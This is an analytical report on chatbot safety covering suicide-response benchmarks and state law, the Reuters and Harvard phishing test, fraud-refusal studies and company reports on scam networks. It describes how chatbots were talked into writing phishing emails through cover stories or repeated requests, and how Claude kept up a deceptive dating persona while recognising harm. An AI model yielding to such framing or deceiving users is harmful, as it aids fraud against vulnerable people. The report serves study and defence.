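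Common Sense Media mostly describes patterns and gives examples, so its findings can't confirm or refute a score like 98.6%. Benchmarks are better for measuring rates. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, May 2026) reported on a benchmark from the company Mpathic. For it, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Of six major models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. The models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases.

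Transluce found the same weakness on a larger scale. It wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult. Automated judges then scored the models' replies for behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they put users in touch with human support more often than older models did. Most of the remaining problems, including those with creative writing, arose when a user presented the situation as a task. Models also occasionally helped with farewell notes.

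Chatbots increasingly offer help and harmful content in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful text they asked for. This is progress, because older models were more likely to supply it without expressing concern, but it makes bad replies harder to count. A grader that only looks for a helpline number would pass them. It is also a reason not to overstate how much the banner protects users, since it can appear next to a reply the model should not have written.

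In an earlier RAND study, *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took a standard assessment of how well people judge replies to someone with suicidal thoughts. Two of the three came close to mental health professionals or did better. But the models only rated replies that others had written, and RAND did not test live conversations. Recognising a good reply is easier than producing one twenty turns into a conversation with someone who is hiding their intentions, so a chatbot can do well on this assessment and still respond badly to a user.

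Newer tests are designed to measure that directly. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, built VERA-MH, in which one model plays a user who may be suicidal, another scores the chatbot's replies against a clinical guide, and the system combines the scores into a rating. Clinicians who applied the guide independently of one another agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.77 after allowing for chance. That is much higher than the agreement among OpenAI's clinicians on GPT-5's replies. This may be partly because rating specific behaviours depends less on personal taste than judging whether a reply was good overall.

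Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, which let researchers repeat the same conversation with many models. They couldn't do that with people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic, but tests with simulated users still can't show whether a reply helps a real person.

### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these voluntary safeguards mandatory. It applies to operators, meaning companies that make a companion chatbot available to people in the state. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details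 on its website. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

Operators have further duties towards users they know are minors, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families suing under this law wouldn't have to prove that a product was defective, which the Raines must do for strict liability, but they would still have to connect the violation to the injury.

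It is unclear whether Claude counts as a companion chatbot. The law defines one as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or internal research.

The safer reading is that the law covers general assistants such as Claude. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its maker intended. Claude converses like a person and can remember earlier chats, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people use it for emotional support. The word "only" in the exemption also makes it hard to apply to a product that will discuss a divorce as well as a spreadsheet. Anthropic could still argue that Claude is a tool for work, since Common Sense Media found no companion features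 in it, and when a tester called Claude a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for its chatbot Pi, cites the California code by section. Anthropic's protocol mentions no law, but it matches the statute's main duties closely enough to suggest that Anthropic wrote it with the statute in mind.

| SB 243 | Anthropic's protocol and product |
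|---|---|
| A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Training and detection to prevent content that "promotes or facilitates" it |
| Referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | The banner, together with Claude's own replies |
| Publication of the protocol's details | A short public document |
| Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts | A commitment to such methods, with no particular one named |
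| A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A notice that the service may not suit some people, including minors |
| A yearly report from July 2027 | Not yet due |

The statute refers to preventing suicide and self-harm content, while Anthropic promises only to prevent content that encourages or enables suicide or self-harm. This difference could matter in court. Read literally, the statute might cover a serious novel about suicide, which Claude will help write with a banner on the screen. A court would probably hesitate to read it so broadly, but the suicide note in Common Sense Media's test would be harder to defend than the novel.

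Publishing a protocol also doesn't show that it works. Anthropic's doesn't give the share of people at risk its classifier detects or the number of banners it shows. SB 243 will require the second number but not the first, which could reward the wrong design. The invented classifier from earlier flags 900 of the 1,000 people at risk in a million conversations, along with 9,990 others, so its operator would report 10,890 referrals. A rival with a stricter classifier might flag 600 of the 1,000 and 500 others, and would report 1,100. The first product would look about ten times worse, even though it reached 300 more people at risk. Anthropic's banner is likely to produce a high count because its trigger is broad. The state would learn more if operators also estimated how many people at risk they missed.

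### New York and the newer laws

New York's law took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. It requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Every companion must also remind users that it isn't human, at the start of a session and every three hours in a long one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York's definition is narrower for a product like Claude, because it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, among other things by asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

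Nearly a dozen states now have laws of this kind, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (Future of Privacy Forum). New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington allow private lawsuits, as California does. Several states require "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, while Connecticut's new law requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to them.

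Hanson objects that there may be no validated method that meets this standard outside clinical settings. Chatbots can usually recognise a plain statement of intent, but in one pilot study a model mistook a remark about thinking of death lately for a philosophical question and offered no help. The criticism is fair, but a regulator could make the standard meaningful by asking operators to test their classifiers on conversations labelled by clinicians and publish the results.

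The laws are also in tension with privacy rules. To detect a risk, a company has to infer something about a user's mental health, and Washington and Connecticut restrict the processing of inferred health data. Oregon's law adds to the conflict by including a user's intent to self-harm, which software can often only guess from context. A banner raises fewer privacy problems than most responses would, because a company can show it during the conversation without sharing a conclusion about the user with anyone else. The classifier still has to read the conversation, and the yearly count requires a record, though the record doesn't need to include names.

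### Does a referral cut the conversation short?

Some clinicians worry that a person who has finally told someone about suicidal thoughts may take a hotline number as a sign that the listener wants to be rid of them. The person may also have called the line before and found it unhelpful. If the chatbot repeats the number in every reply, they may stop talking and lose what may have been their only support that night.

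Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its protocol, which describes feeling heard and less isolated as critical to getting through a crisis. The company aims to train Claude to stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people.

Sentio's *Original Research*, a comparison of how several chatbots respond to mental health crises, presents the case for stopping the exchange and firmly directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis service. This might be more responsible for a system that can do little to keep anyone safe. Sentio concludes that more research is needed to tell which approach reduces risk. Common Sense Media leans towards a quick handover to real-world care, and criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in sensitive conversations instead.

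The objection is strong against a product that ends the chat or replaces its replies with a script. It is much weaker against a banner, which appears beside the conversation while Claude continues it. None of the state laws that Hanson reviewed sets a threshold for ending a chat, so operators can make a referral and keep talking. A 2026 California bill, AB 1988 (the PAUSE Act), would push them further towards interrupting chats. It provides for "interruption pauses" and yearly reports about them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The clinical objection applies far more to a forced pause than to anything in SB 243.

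It is still hard for Claude to decide when and how often to mention a helpline in its replies. Anthropic could test this without withholding help from anyone by showing every user the banner, varying how soon and in what words Claude brings up other support, and comparing how many people open the helpline page and how many keep talking. Neither number would prove that anyone is safer, but if an early mention led more people to a helpline without making them leave, the case against mentioning one early would be much weaker.

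## The Reuters and Harvard phishing test: will chatbots write scams, and do the scams work?

Unlike the users in the self-harm cases, a scammer's victims never see the chat. To protect them, the company has to recognise what its user is doing and stop helping. In 2025, Reuters reporters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether popular chatbots would refuse to write phishing emails, and whether the emails would fool anyone. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give away private information or send money.

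### How the refusals gave way

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote one and added a warning not to use it in the real world. The other five mostly refused when a request was plainly fraudulent, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as research on phishing or a novel about scammers. Sometimes asking again was enough. ChatGPT, running the newly released GPT-5, first replied that the request was for a scam. After a polite second request, it wrote what it described as ethical fundraising emails for a fictional charity.

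The same chatbot could also answer the same request differently in a new session. Grok refused one request and fulfilled it a few minutes later. Gemini turned down a journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher, but helped another who told a similar story the same day. A single refusal is weak protection, because a scammer can try again and may need only one email. If a chatbot refuses nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the scammer a 65% chance of getting at least one email.

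Google retrained Gemini after Reuters shared its findings, but declined to give details of the changes. Anthropic said that phishing breaks its rules and that it may suspend or close the accounts of people who use Claude for it. OpenAI declined to comment on the GPT-5 results, but said it relies on several layers of safety, including investigators who look for scammers and cut them off. Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge and said it invests in safeguards. DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

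### What the volunteers did

The reporters collected several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, much as a criminal group might. They left out Gemini's because they had too few volunteers to test six chatbots. Heiding sent the emails to 108 unpaid volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California. The volunteers had consented to a study described as behavioural research about emails, with no mention of phishing in that description, and a Harvard ethics committee had approved the study. Anyone who clicked a link reached a page that explained the study and asked a few questions. The researchers took no money or bank details.

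Twelve people clicked, or 11%. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, give the results by chatbot.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

(These rows add up to 269 emails, one more than the total of 268 in the paper.)

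Reuters points out that the study was not designed to compare chatbots, so the table is not a reliable ranking. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, 33 emails would still draw no clicks about 22% of the time. The emails also differed in subject. One drew clicks from about 9% of people, according to *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, Lermen's own account of the project.

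The 11% needs care too. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.111 × 0.889/108) ≈ 3 percentage points,

and a 95% confidence interval suited to small counts runs from 6.5% to 18.4%. That range covers only the luck of the draw among similar volunteers. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been unusually cautious, because they knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days. The opposite is also possible, since people who have agreed to receive emails from a study may be readier to open them. And the reporters' choice of the most persuasive emails probably raised the rate.

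The 11% figure also counts people, who received one to three emails each. Only 4.5% of the emails drew a click, and sending each person a fourth or fifth email would probably have raised the 11%. Reuters offers one outside comparison, from the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded. The chatbots' emails did slightly worse than that at 4.5%, although comparing the 5.8% with the 11% makes them look almost twice as effective. Neither comparison is very informative, because employees and retired volunteers are such different groups.

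The study measured only clicks, so its 11% figure can't be used to estimate how much money people would lose. After clicking, a victim still has to believe the page that opens and enter card details or send money, and the payment has to go through. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

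### Are AI-written scams better than human ones?

The test on older volunteers included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the scams more effective. Three other trials made that comparison.

The earliest, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using a set of psychological principles called the V-Triad. For the second, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalised phishing email (known as spear phishing), mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the third and largest, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to about 7,700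 people at a university as part of its security training.

| Trial | People | Generic emails | AI-written | Human-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | about 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Click rates are comparable only within each row, because recruits in different rows had very different expectations. Heiding and colleagues told their recruits to expect targeted marketing emails and asked for their affiliation and field of work at sign-up, which helped the tool find the right person. This may explain why over half clicked.

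The second trial is the source of the common claim that AI now phishes as well as human experts, but it is weak evidence for that claim. The 101 participants were in four groups of about 25, so the true difference between the experts and the AI could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The trial is good evidence that personalised emails work better than generic ones.

Czybik and colleagues tested far more people and found that human-personalised emails worked more than twice as well as AI-personalised ones, while generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. Only about 100 people received the human-personalised emails, so their success rate has a margin of error of roughly eight points, which is too small to explain the gap. The researchers ran open models on their own computers and used only what a web search of the email address turned up, so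 a better-equipped attacker might do better.

KSL's 2026 article *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people were more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated scam of the kind that builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers, and were more likely to do what it asked. Chatbots may be better suited to long conversations than to single emails.

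For a criminal, though, cost probably matters more than who writes the best emails. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents personalising each email, or about 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. A person who spent ten minutes on each email and got 24.2% of recipients to click would work for about 40 minutes per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, so AI can make fraud worse even if its emails are mediocre.

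### Refusal rates since the test

Heiding and Lermen also measured refusals more systematically. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, split evenly among four kinds: openly malicious requests, requests that claimed research authority, requests that didn't mention any crime, and requests that told the model to switch off safety rules. Another model judged the answers and counted an email as a failure to refuse even if it came with an educational disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one kind of request.

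The UK's AI Security Institute got more reassuring results. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 tests on 14 models, covering romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of company bosses. In 88.5% of cases the model refused or produced nothing a criminal could use. Only 5.6% of answers contained material ready for use, though the share was 22.5% for models with their safeguards removed.

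These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 88.5% counts answers with generic information as well as refusals. Mai and colleagues also tested every stage of a crime, from planning to evading detection, while Reuters mostly wanted an email, which is one of the easiest things to get. The researchers fixed their prompts in advance, so they couldn't push back after a refusal as the reporters did. More than half of the model settings in their study were versions of Claude, which tended to help least, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

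The best evidence on current models comes from the security company F-Secure. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave ten models the role of an online seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which nothing arrives. Each model held 120 conversations with buyers, also played by that model, who ranged from trusting to very wary. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The table covers the developers whose chatbots Reuters had tested, except Google, which had no model in the study.

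| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |

Grok readily wrote scams for Reuters in 2025, but its successor refused every time. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact. It still shows that a developer's reputation from one test can be out of date within about a year.

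Counting only refusals would be misleading for the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, about as rarely as DeepSeek's model, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until the furniture arrived. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money, and by that measure Opus was fairly safe and DeepSeek's model was not.

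Recognising the scam helped, but didn't always prevent it. In 472 conversations the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. Some models reasoned that they meant to deliver the furniture, which doesn't protect a buyer who can't check. *GuardPhish* (2026) describes a similar gap in older open models, several of which could label a request as phishing but still wrote the material when asked.

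The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation, so the 61% doesn't predict results for human victims. The request is also ambiguous, because the seller's instructions never mention a scam or state that the furniture doesn't exist. They do include warning signs, such as discouraging collection and refusing cash, but an honest seller who prefers to deliver and avoid cash could give nearly the same instructions. A model that follows them has ignored a risk, which is a less serious failure than agreeing to steal.

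### Why one message isn't enough

Every test of this kind faces the difficulty that malicious and legitimate messages "can be identical in form", as Heiding and Lermen put it. For example, the secretary of a tree-planting charity and a scammer who has invented one could use exactly the same words to ask a chatbot for a short, friendly email inviting a gardening club to support the charity, with a space for a link.

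| | Secretary | Fraudster | Can a classifier see it in the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience, tone and appeal for money | Same | Same | Yes |
| Whether the charity exists | It does | It doesn't | No |
| Where the link will lead | The charity's website | A page that steals card details | No |
| Other requests from the account | A few newsletters | Hundreds of appeals under different names | No, only in the account's history |

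When a scammer and an honest person request the same email in the same words, a classifier that reads only the request must give them the same score. No threshold can separate them, and a more powerful model would do no better. Flagging every such request would mostly stop honest people. The scammer's email is harmful because it makes a false claim about the sender. Unlike instructions for self-harm, it contains no dangerous knowledge.

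The classifier has more evidence of fraud if the scammer admits that the charity is fake, or asks for an email in the name of a tax office or a well-known bank. Such requests are worth refusing, and the chatbots in the Reuters test often refused them at first. But a scammer can learn to leave out the incriminating details. Classifiers trained against jailbreaks may catch some cover stories, but a scammer can simply ask for a charity email without giving a cover story.

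Mai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers rated how usable each answer was from 1 to 6. For identity theft, which involved more technical requests, answers averaged 1.17 when the user stated a criminal purpose and 1.89 when the user gave an innocent one. The stated purpose made less difference for romance scams and scams that impersonate bosses, where the researchers note that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear.

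Recipients also have trouble telling phishing from legitimate email. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people sorting emails mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of the legitimate emails for phishing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written targeted emails less suspicious than real phishing samples, and they were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

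Heiding and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict this. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 381 emails, and it detected 97.25% of the phishing with no false positives, so many phishing emails evidently contain clues. But attackers can use the same models to revise an email until it passes, and the sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of just under 1%, which would be a nuisance in a busy inbox. Mail filters can also check the sender's address and the link's destination, which don't exist yet when a chatbot writes the draft. This is why Heiding and Lermen have more confidence in verifying senders, including identity checks for people who register web domains. A chatbot could look up a charity in a public register, but small honest groups may not be listed, and a fraudster can use the name of a listed charity.

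Criminals also ask chatbots for help with much more than writing emails. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and compose believable answers to victims' questions. A request to translate a friendly message gives a chatbot no reason to refuse, so a company has to look for patterns across one or more accounts to find these users.

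## The Poipet scam network: detection by account and not by message

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI published a report on a scam network that had used ChatGPT for translation and many other tasks. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The operators were probably in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds, large sites where criminal groups house the people who carry out online fraud.

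According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often combined them. An operator might use a dating persona to win someone's trust, then recommend a fake investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as police officers and told people to pay fines for serious crimes.

### What the scammers used ChatGPT for

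The operators used ChatGPT to write messages to their targets and translate the conversations. They also used it to create dating profiles and fake investment experts, and to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Some requests were for ordinary office work, such as drafting announcements, translating between staff, and recording workers' debts and fines.

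OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) uses the same three stages and covers two other Cambodian operations. OpenAI named them Date Bait, a fake dating service for Indonesian men, and False Witness, a group of fake law firms that offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams.

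| Stage | Poipet | Date Bait | False Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, social media content, dating profiles | Paid social media ads that led to a flirtatious AI chatbot | Social media posts and ads for the law firms |
| Zing | Romance, promises of "risk-free" returns, appeals for secrecy, bonuses about to expire | Sexual conversation, then pressure from a "mentor" to complete paid tasks | Reassurance from fake lawyers, who promised to charge nothing until the money was back |
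| Sting | Deposits to unlock winnings, activation fees, invented fines | Rising payments and a last, larger demand that the scammers called the "kill" | Fees in advance, including a 15% "service fee" |

Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, told Fox News that he wants to stop scams at the ping, the first message to a victim, because that prevents the most harm (*OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*). But the ping is also the hardest stage to recognise from its text, because a friendly greeting could come from anyone. A classifier has much better evidence at the sting, when the scammer asks for money, because few honest people need a message demanding a deposit before they release a prize. By then, though, the victim may already be paying.

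### Why a translation looked harmless

Stubbs says scammers most often misuse ChatGPT for basic translation. They paste in a victim's message, get a translation and ask for help with the next reply. Couples who don't share a language do the same. An advertisement for a job in Poipet with free flights and a work permit could come from a hotel, and a list of salary deductions could come from any payroll office.

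OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, calls such requests a "gray zone". OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single interactions, so that it can catch scammers without disrupting ordinary users.

Some invented numbers show how several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer. Half of the scammers' accounts translate affectionate messages to several different people, but only 1% of other accounts do. Half promote investments, again compared with 1% of other accounts. A fifth keep records of workers' debts and fines, compared with 0.1%. Each sign multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, so if the signs are independent, an account that shows all three has

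odds = (1 / 9,999) × 50 × 50 × 200 ≈ 50 to 1.

An account with only the affectionate messages has a 0.5% chance of belonging to a scammer. Adding the investments raises it to 20%, and adding the debt records raises it to 98%. Real signs are not fully independent (an international matchmaking agency might show more than one of them), so a person should still check the account before closing it.

Scam centres also divide the work among their staff. Date Bait had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the workers. If each worker has a separate account, each account may show only one sign of the scam, and the chatbot company has to connect the accounts to see the pattern.

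OpenAI calls the Poipet accounts a coordinated network but doesn't explain how it connected them. Its October 2025 report describes hacking cases that suggest possible methods. In one case, a group of Korean-language accounts was active in the same narrow periods, and each account seemed to have its own technical job. In another, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. A shared internet connection would be weaker evidence, because strangers can share one at a hotel or through a VPN service.

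Even a whole conversation may not be enough to detect a scam. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested popular safety filters on dialogues from scams that use a feigned romance to sell a fake investment. The filters detected 0.0% of them, though a filter with no category for fraud, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, could hardly be expected to do better.

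Some of the Poipet requests, such as those for a fake passport or a police notice demanding a fine, would be suspicious from any account. A good filter should stop many of these without checking the user's history. The scammers did get images of forged documents, so the safeguards on single requests failed at least some of the time. OpenAI does not say how many requests ChatGPT refused.

### The tip from WhatsApp

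OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. It then banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the operators to return, and shared indicators with other companies and the authorities. Indicators are details, such as a web domain or an internet address, that another company can search for in its own records.

A good tip makes detection much easier. In the invented example, an account with one weak sign had a 0.5% chance of belonging to a scammer. If WhatsApp had named that account, and half of its tips were right, the chance would be 98%. WhatsApp can also see things that OpenAI can't, including how many strangers an account contacts and how many of them report it.

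Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has helped in several earlier cases. A tip from Meta led OpenAI (2025) to a Cambodian job scam whose operators mostly used ChatGPT to translate short comments between Urdu and English. In August 2025, Meta announced that it and OpenAI had disrupted another Cambodian scam centre, according to SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Takes Down 6.8 Million Accounts Linked to Criminal Scam Centers*. WhatsApp removed the 6.8 million accounts in the headline during the first half of that year.

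### Anthropic's dating-app case

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a larger and more automated scheme. An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, although it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users paid to keep matching and chatting.

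The apps had roughly one real person for every three AI personas. These workers were paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the service seemed genuine. The apps used other companies' models to suggest replies for the workers and edit the profile pictures.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the payments happened elsewhere in the software. Anthropic concludes that the deception was not visible within any exchange. That may excuse its safeguards slightly too much, because the instructions also told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. A lawful companion app has little reason to forbid its chatbot from admitting that it is automated, and California's SB 243 may require the app to disclose this. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm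 in its reasoning, including harm to users who had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

The table sets out what the two companies say about how they found these schemes.

| Case | What a single request looked like | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scam (OpenAI, February 2025) | A short translation | Tip from Meta |
| Text-message investment scam (OpenAI, October 2025) | Translation of a group chat, in which the scammers had written every part | Not stated, though an OpenAI investigator received one of the texts |
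| Date Bait and False Witness (OpenAI, February 2026) | An advertisement, a translation, a reply in the style of a lawyer | Not stated |
| Poipet (OpenAI, July 2026) | A translation, a profile, a staff record | Lead from WhatsApp |
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | A companion chatbot's next message | Not stated |

Anthropic has been more open about its general methods. It said in March 2025 that it had detected several misuse cases using classifiers, hierarchical summarisation and Clio, a tool that groups large numbers of conversations by subject (Anthropic, 2025). Google says it limits abuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and closing malicious accounts. Neither statement shows how many scams these methods find without outside help.

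Translation, fake personas and the combination of AI with older tools recur in these cases. Stubbs describes the change as "an evolution rather than a revolution", and OpenAI's February report supports him with its finding that the way a scam reaches people, for example through targeted advertisements, greatly affects its success, however much AI the scammers use. Bans on messaging services may therefore do more damage than bans on chatbots, because a group can replace ChatGPT with another translation tool but loses contact with its victims if it loses its WhatsApp accounts.

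### When victims paste in the same words

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. It reported evidence that people use ChatGPT to spot and avoid scams millions of times a month. For every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT help people correctly identify the scam.

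This is a problem for a filter that looks for scam text. If the ratio were exactly three to one, counted in conversations, and ChatGPT blocked every conversation containing a scam message, three out of four blocked conversations would belong to people trying to protect themselves, even if the classifier recognised scam messages perfectly.

Victims and scammers often ask for different things. Someone who is worried asks whether a message is genuine, while a scammer asks for the next message. But a victim who suspects nothing may ask ChatGPT to translate a new girlfriend's message or help with a reply, and the scammer at the other end may ask for the same help. In these cases, ChatGPT could help and add a warning that the conversation resembles a known scam. A scammer would ignore the warning, but it might save a victim's money. The same reasoning favours a broad trigger for Claude's crisis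 banner. A ban needs evidence from the account as well as the messages, since someone on a bank's fraud team might paste in more scam messages than most scammers do.

The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not explained how it made it, or whether it counted messages, conversations or users. The estimate must also depend on how many scam uses OpenAI detected. If it missed half, a measured ratio of three to one would really be 1.5 to one. "Up to" means that three is the upper limit, so if people check for scams 3 million times a month, and OpenAI counted both uses in the same way, scammers use ChatGPT at least 1 million times a month.

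A ratio of uses also doesn't measure benefit against harm. One scammer can use a translated script on hundreds of people, while a person who checks a text message usually protects only themselves, and might not have paid anyway.

### Outside tips and unknown delays

A reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the Poipet network had used ChatGPT before OpenAI stopped it, and why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp to notice it.

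OpenAI says it disrupted the network earlier in 2026 but has given no dates for the network's first activity, the tip or the bans. Any delay between the first activity and the bans matters because these operations take money continuously. Judging by the scammers' messages, Date Bait may have been making thousands of dollars a day. At an assumed $3,000 a day, each extra month would cost its victims about $90,000. The losses from the Poipet network are unknown. OpenAI thinks the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and the operators mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

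OpenAI's reliance on tips from WhatsApp is easier to defend. A single translation gives OpenAI little evidence of a scam, and it would be foolish to ignore better evidence from another company. Stubbs considers information sharing one of the most useful things companies can do against scams. Still, a system that depends on tips will miss scams on services that don't send any. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing the share of scam networks it finds on its own and the usual time between an account's first scam request and its ban.

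Companies have begun to share signals more formally. OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord promising to share intelligence about threats, according to Courington (2026) in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*.

A US government operation in May 2026 suggests what sharing information can achieve. Federal investigators told companies about specific targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies searched their own services. IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports that the companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts and froze over $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. Thai police arrested seven people. The announcement names Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the participants, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

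Criminals can register accounts in bulk, as Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes in a section on police impersonation, so the amount of money is a better guide to the scale of the problem than the large number of accounts. Americans reported losing more than $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, so $3.8 million is less than five hours' worth of those losses.

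Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly links an honest user to a scam and others act on its indicators without checking, that person could lose several accounts at once and not know which company to appeal to. Each company should therefore investigate before acting on another company's indicators.

### Bans, returns and other models

OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban and change some of their habits to avoid detection. One Cambodian group told ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned a similar group's fake investment chats, the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

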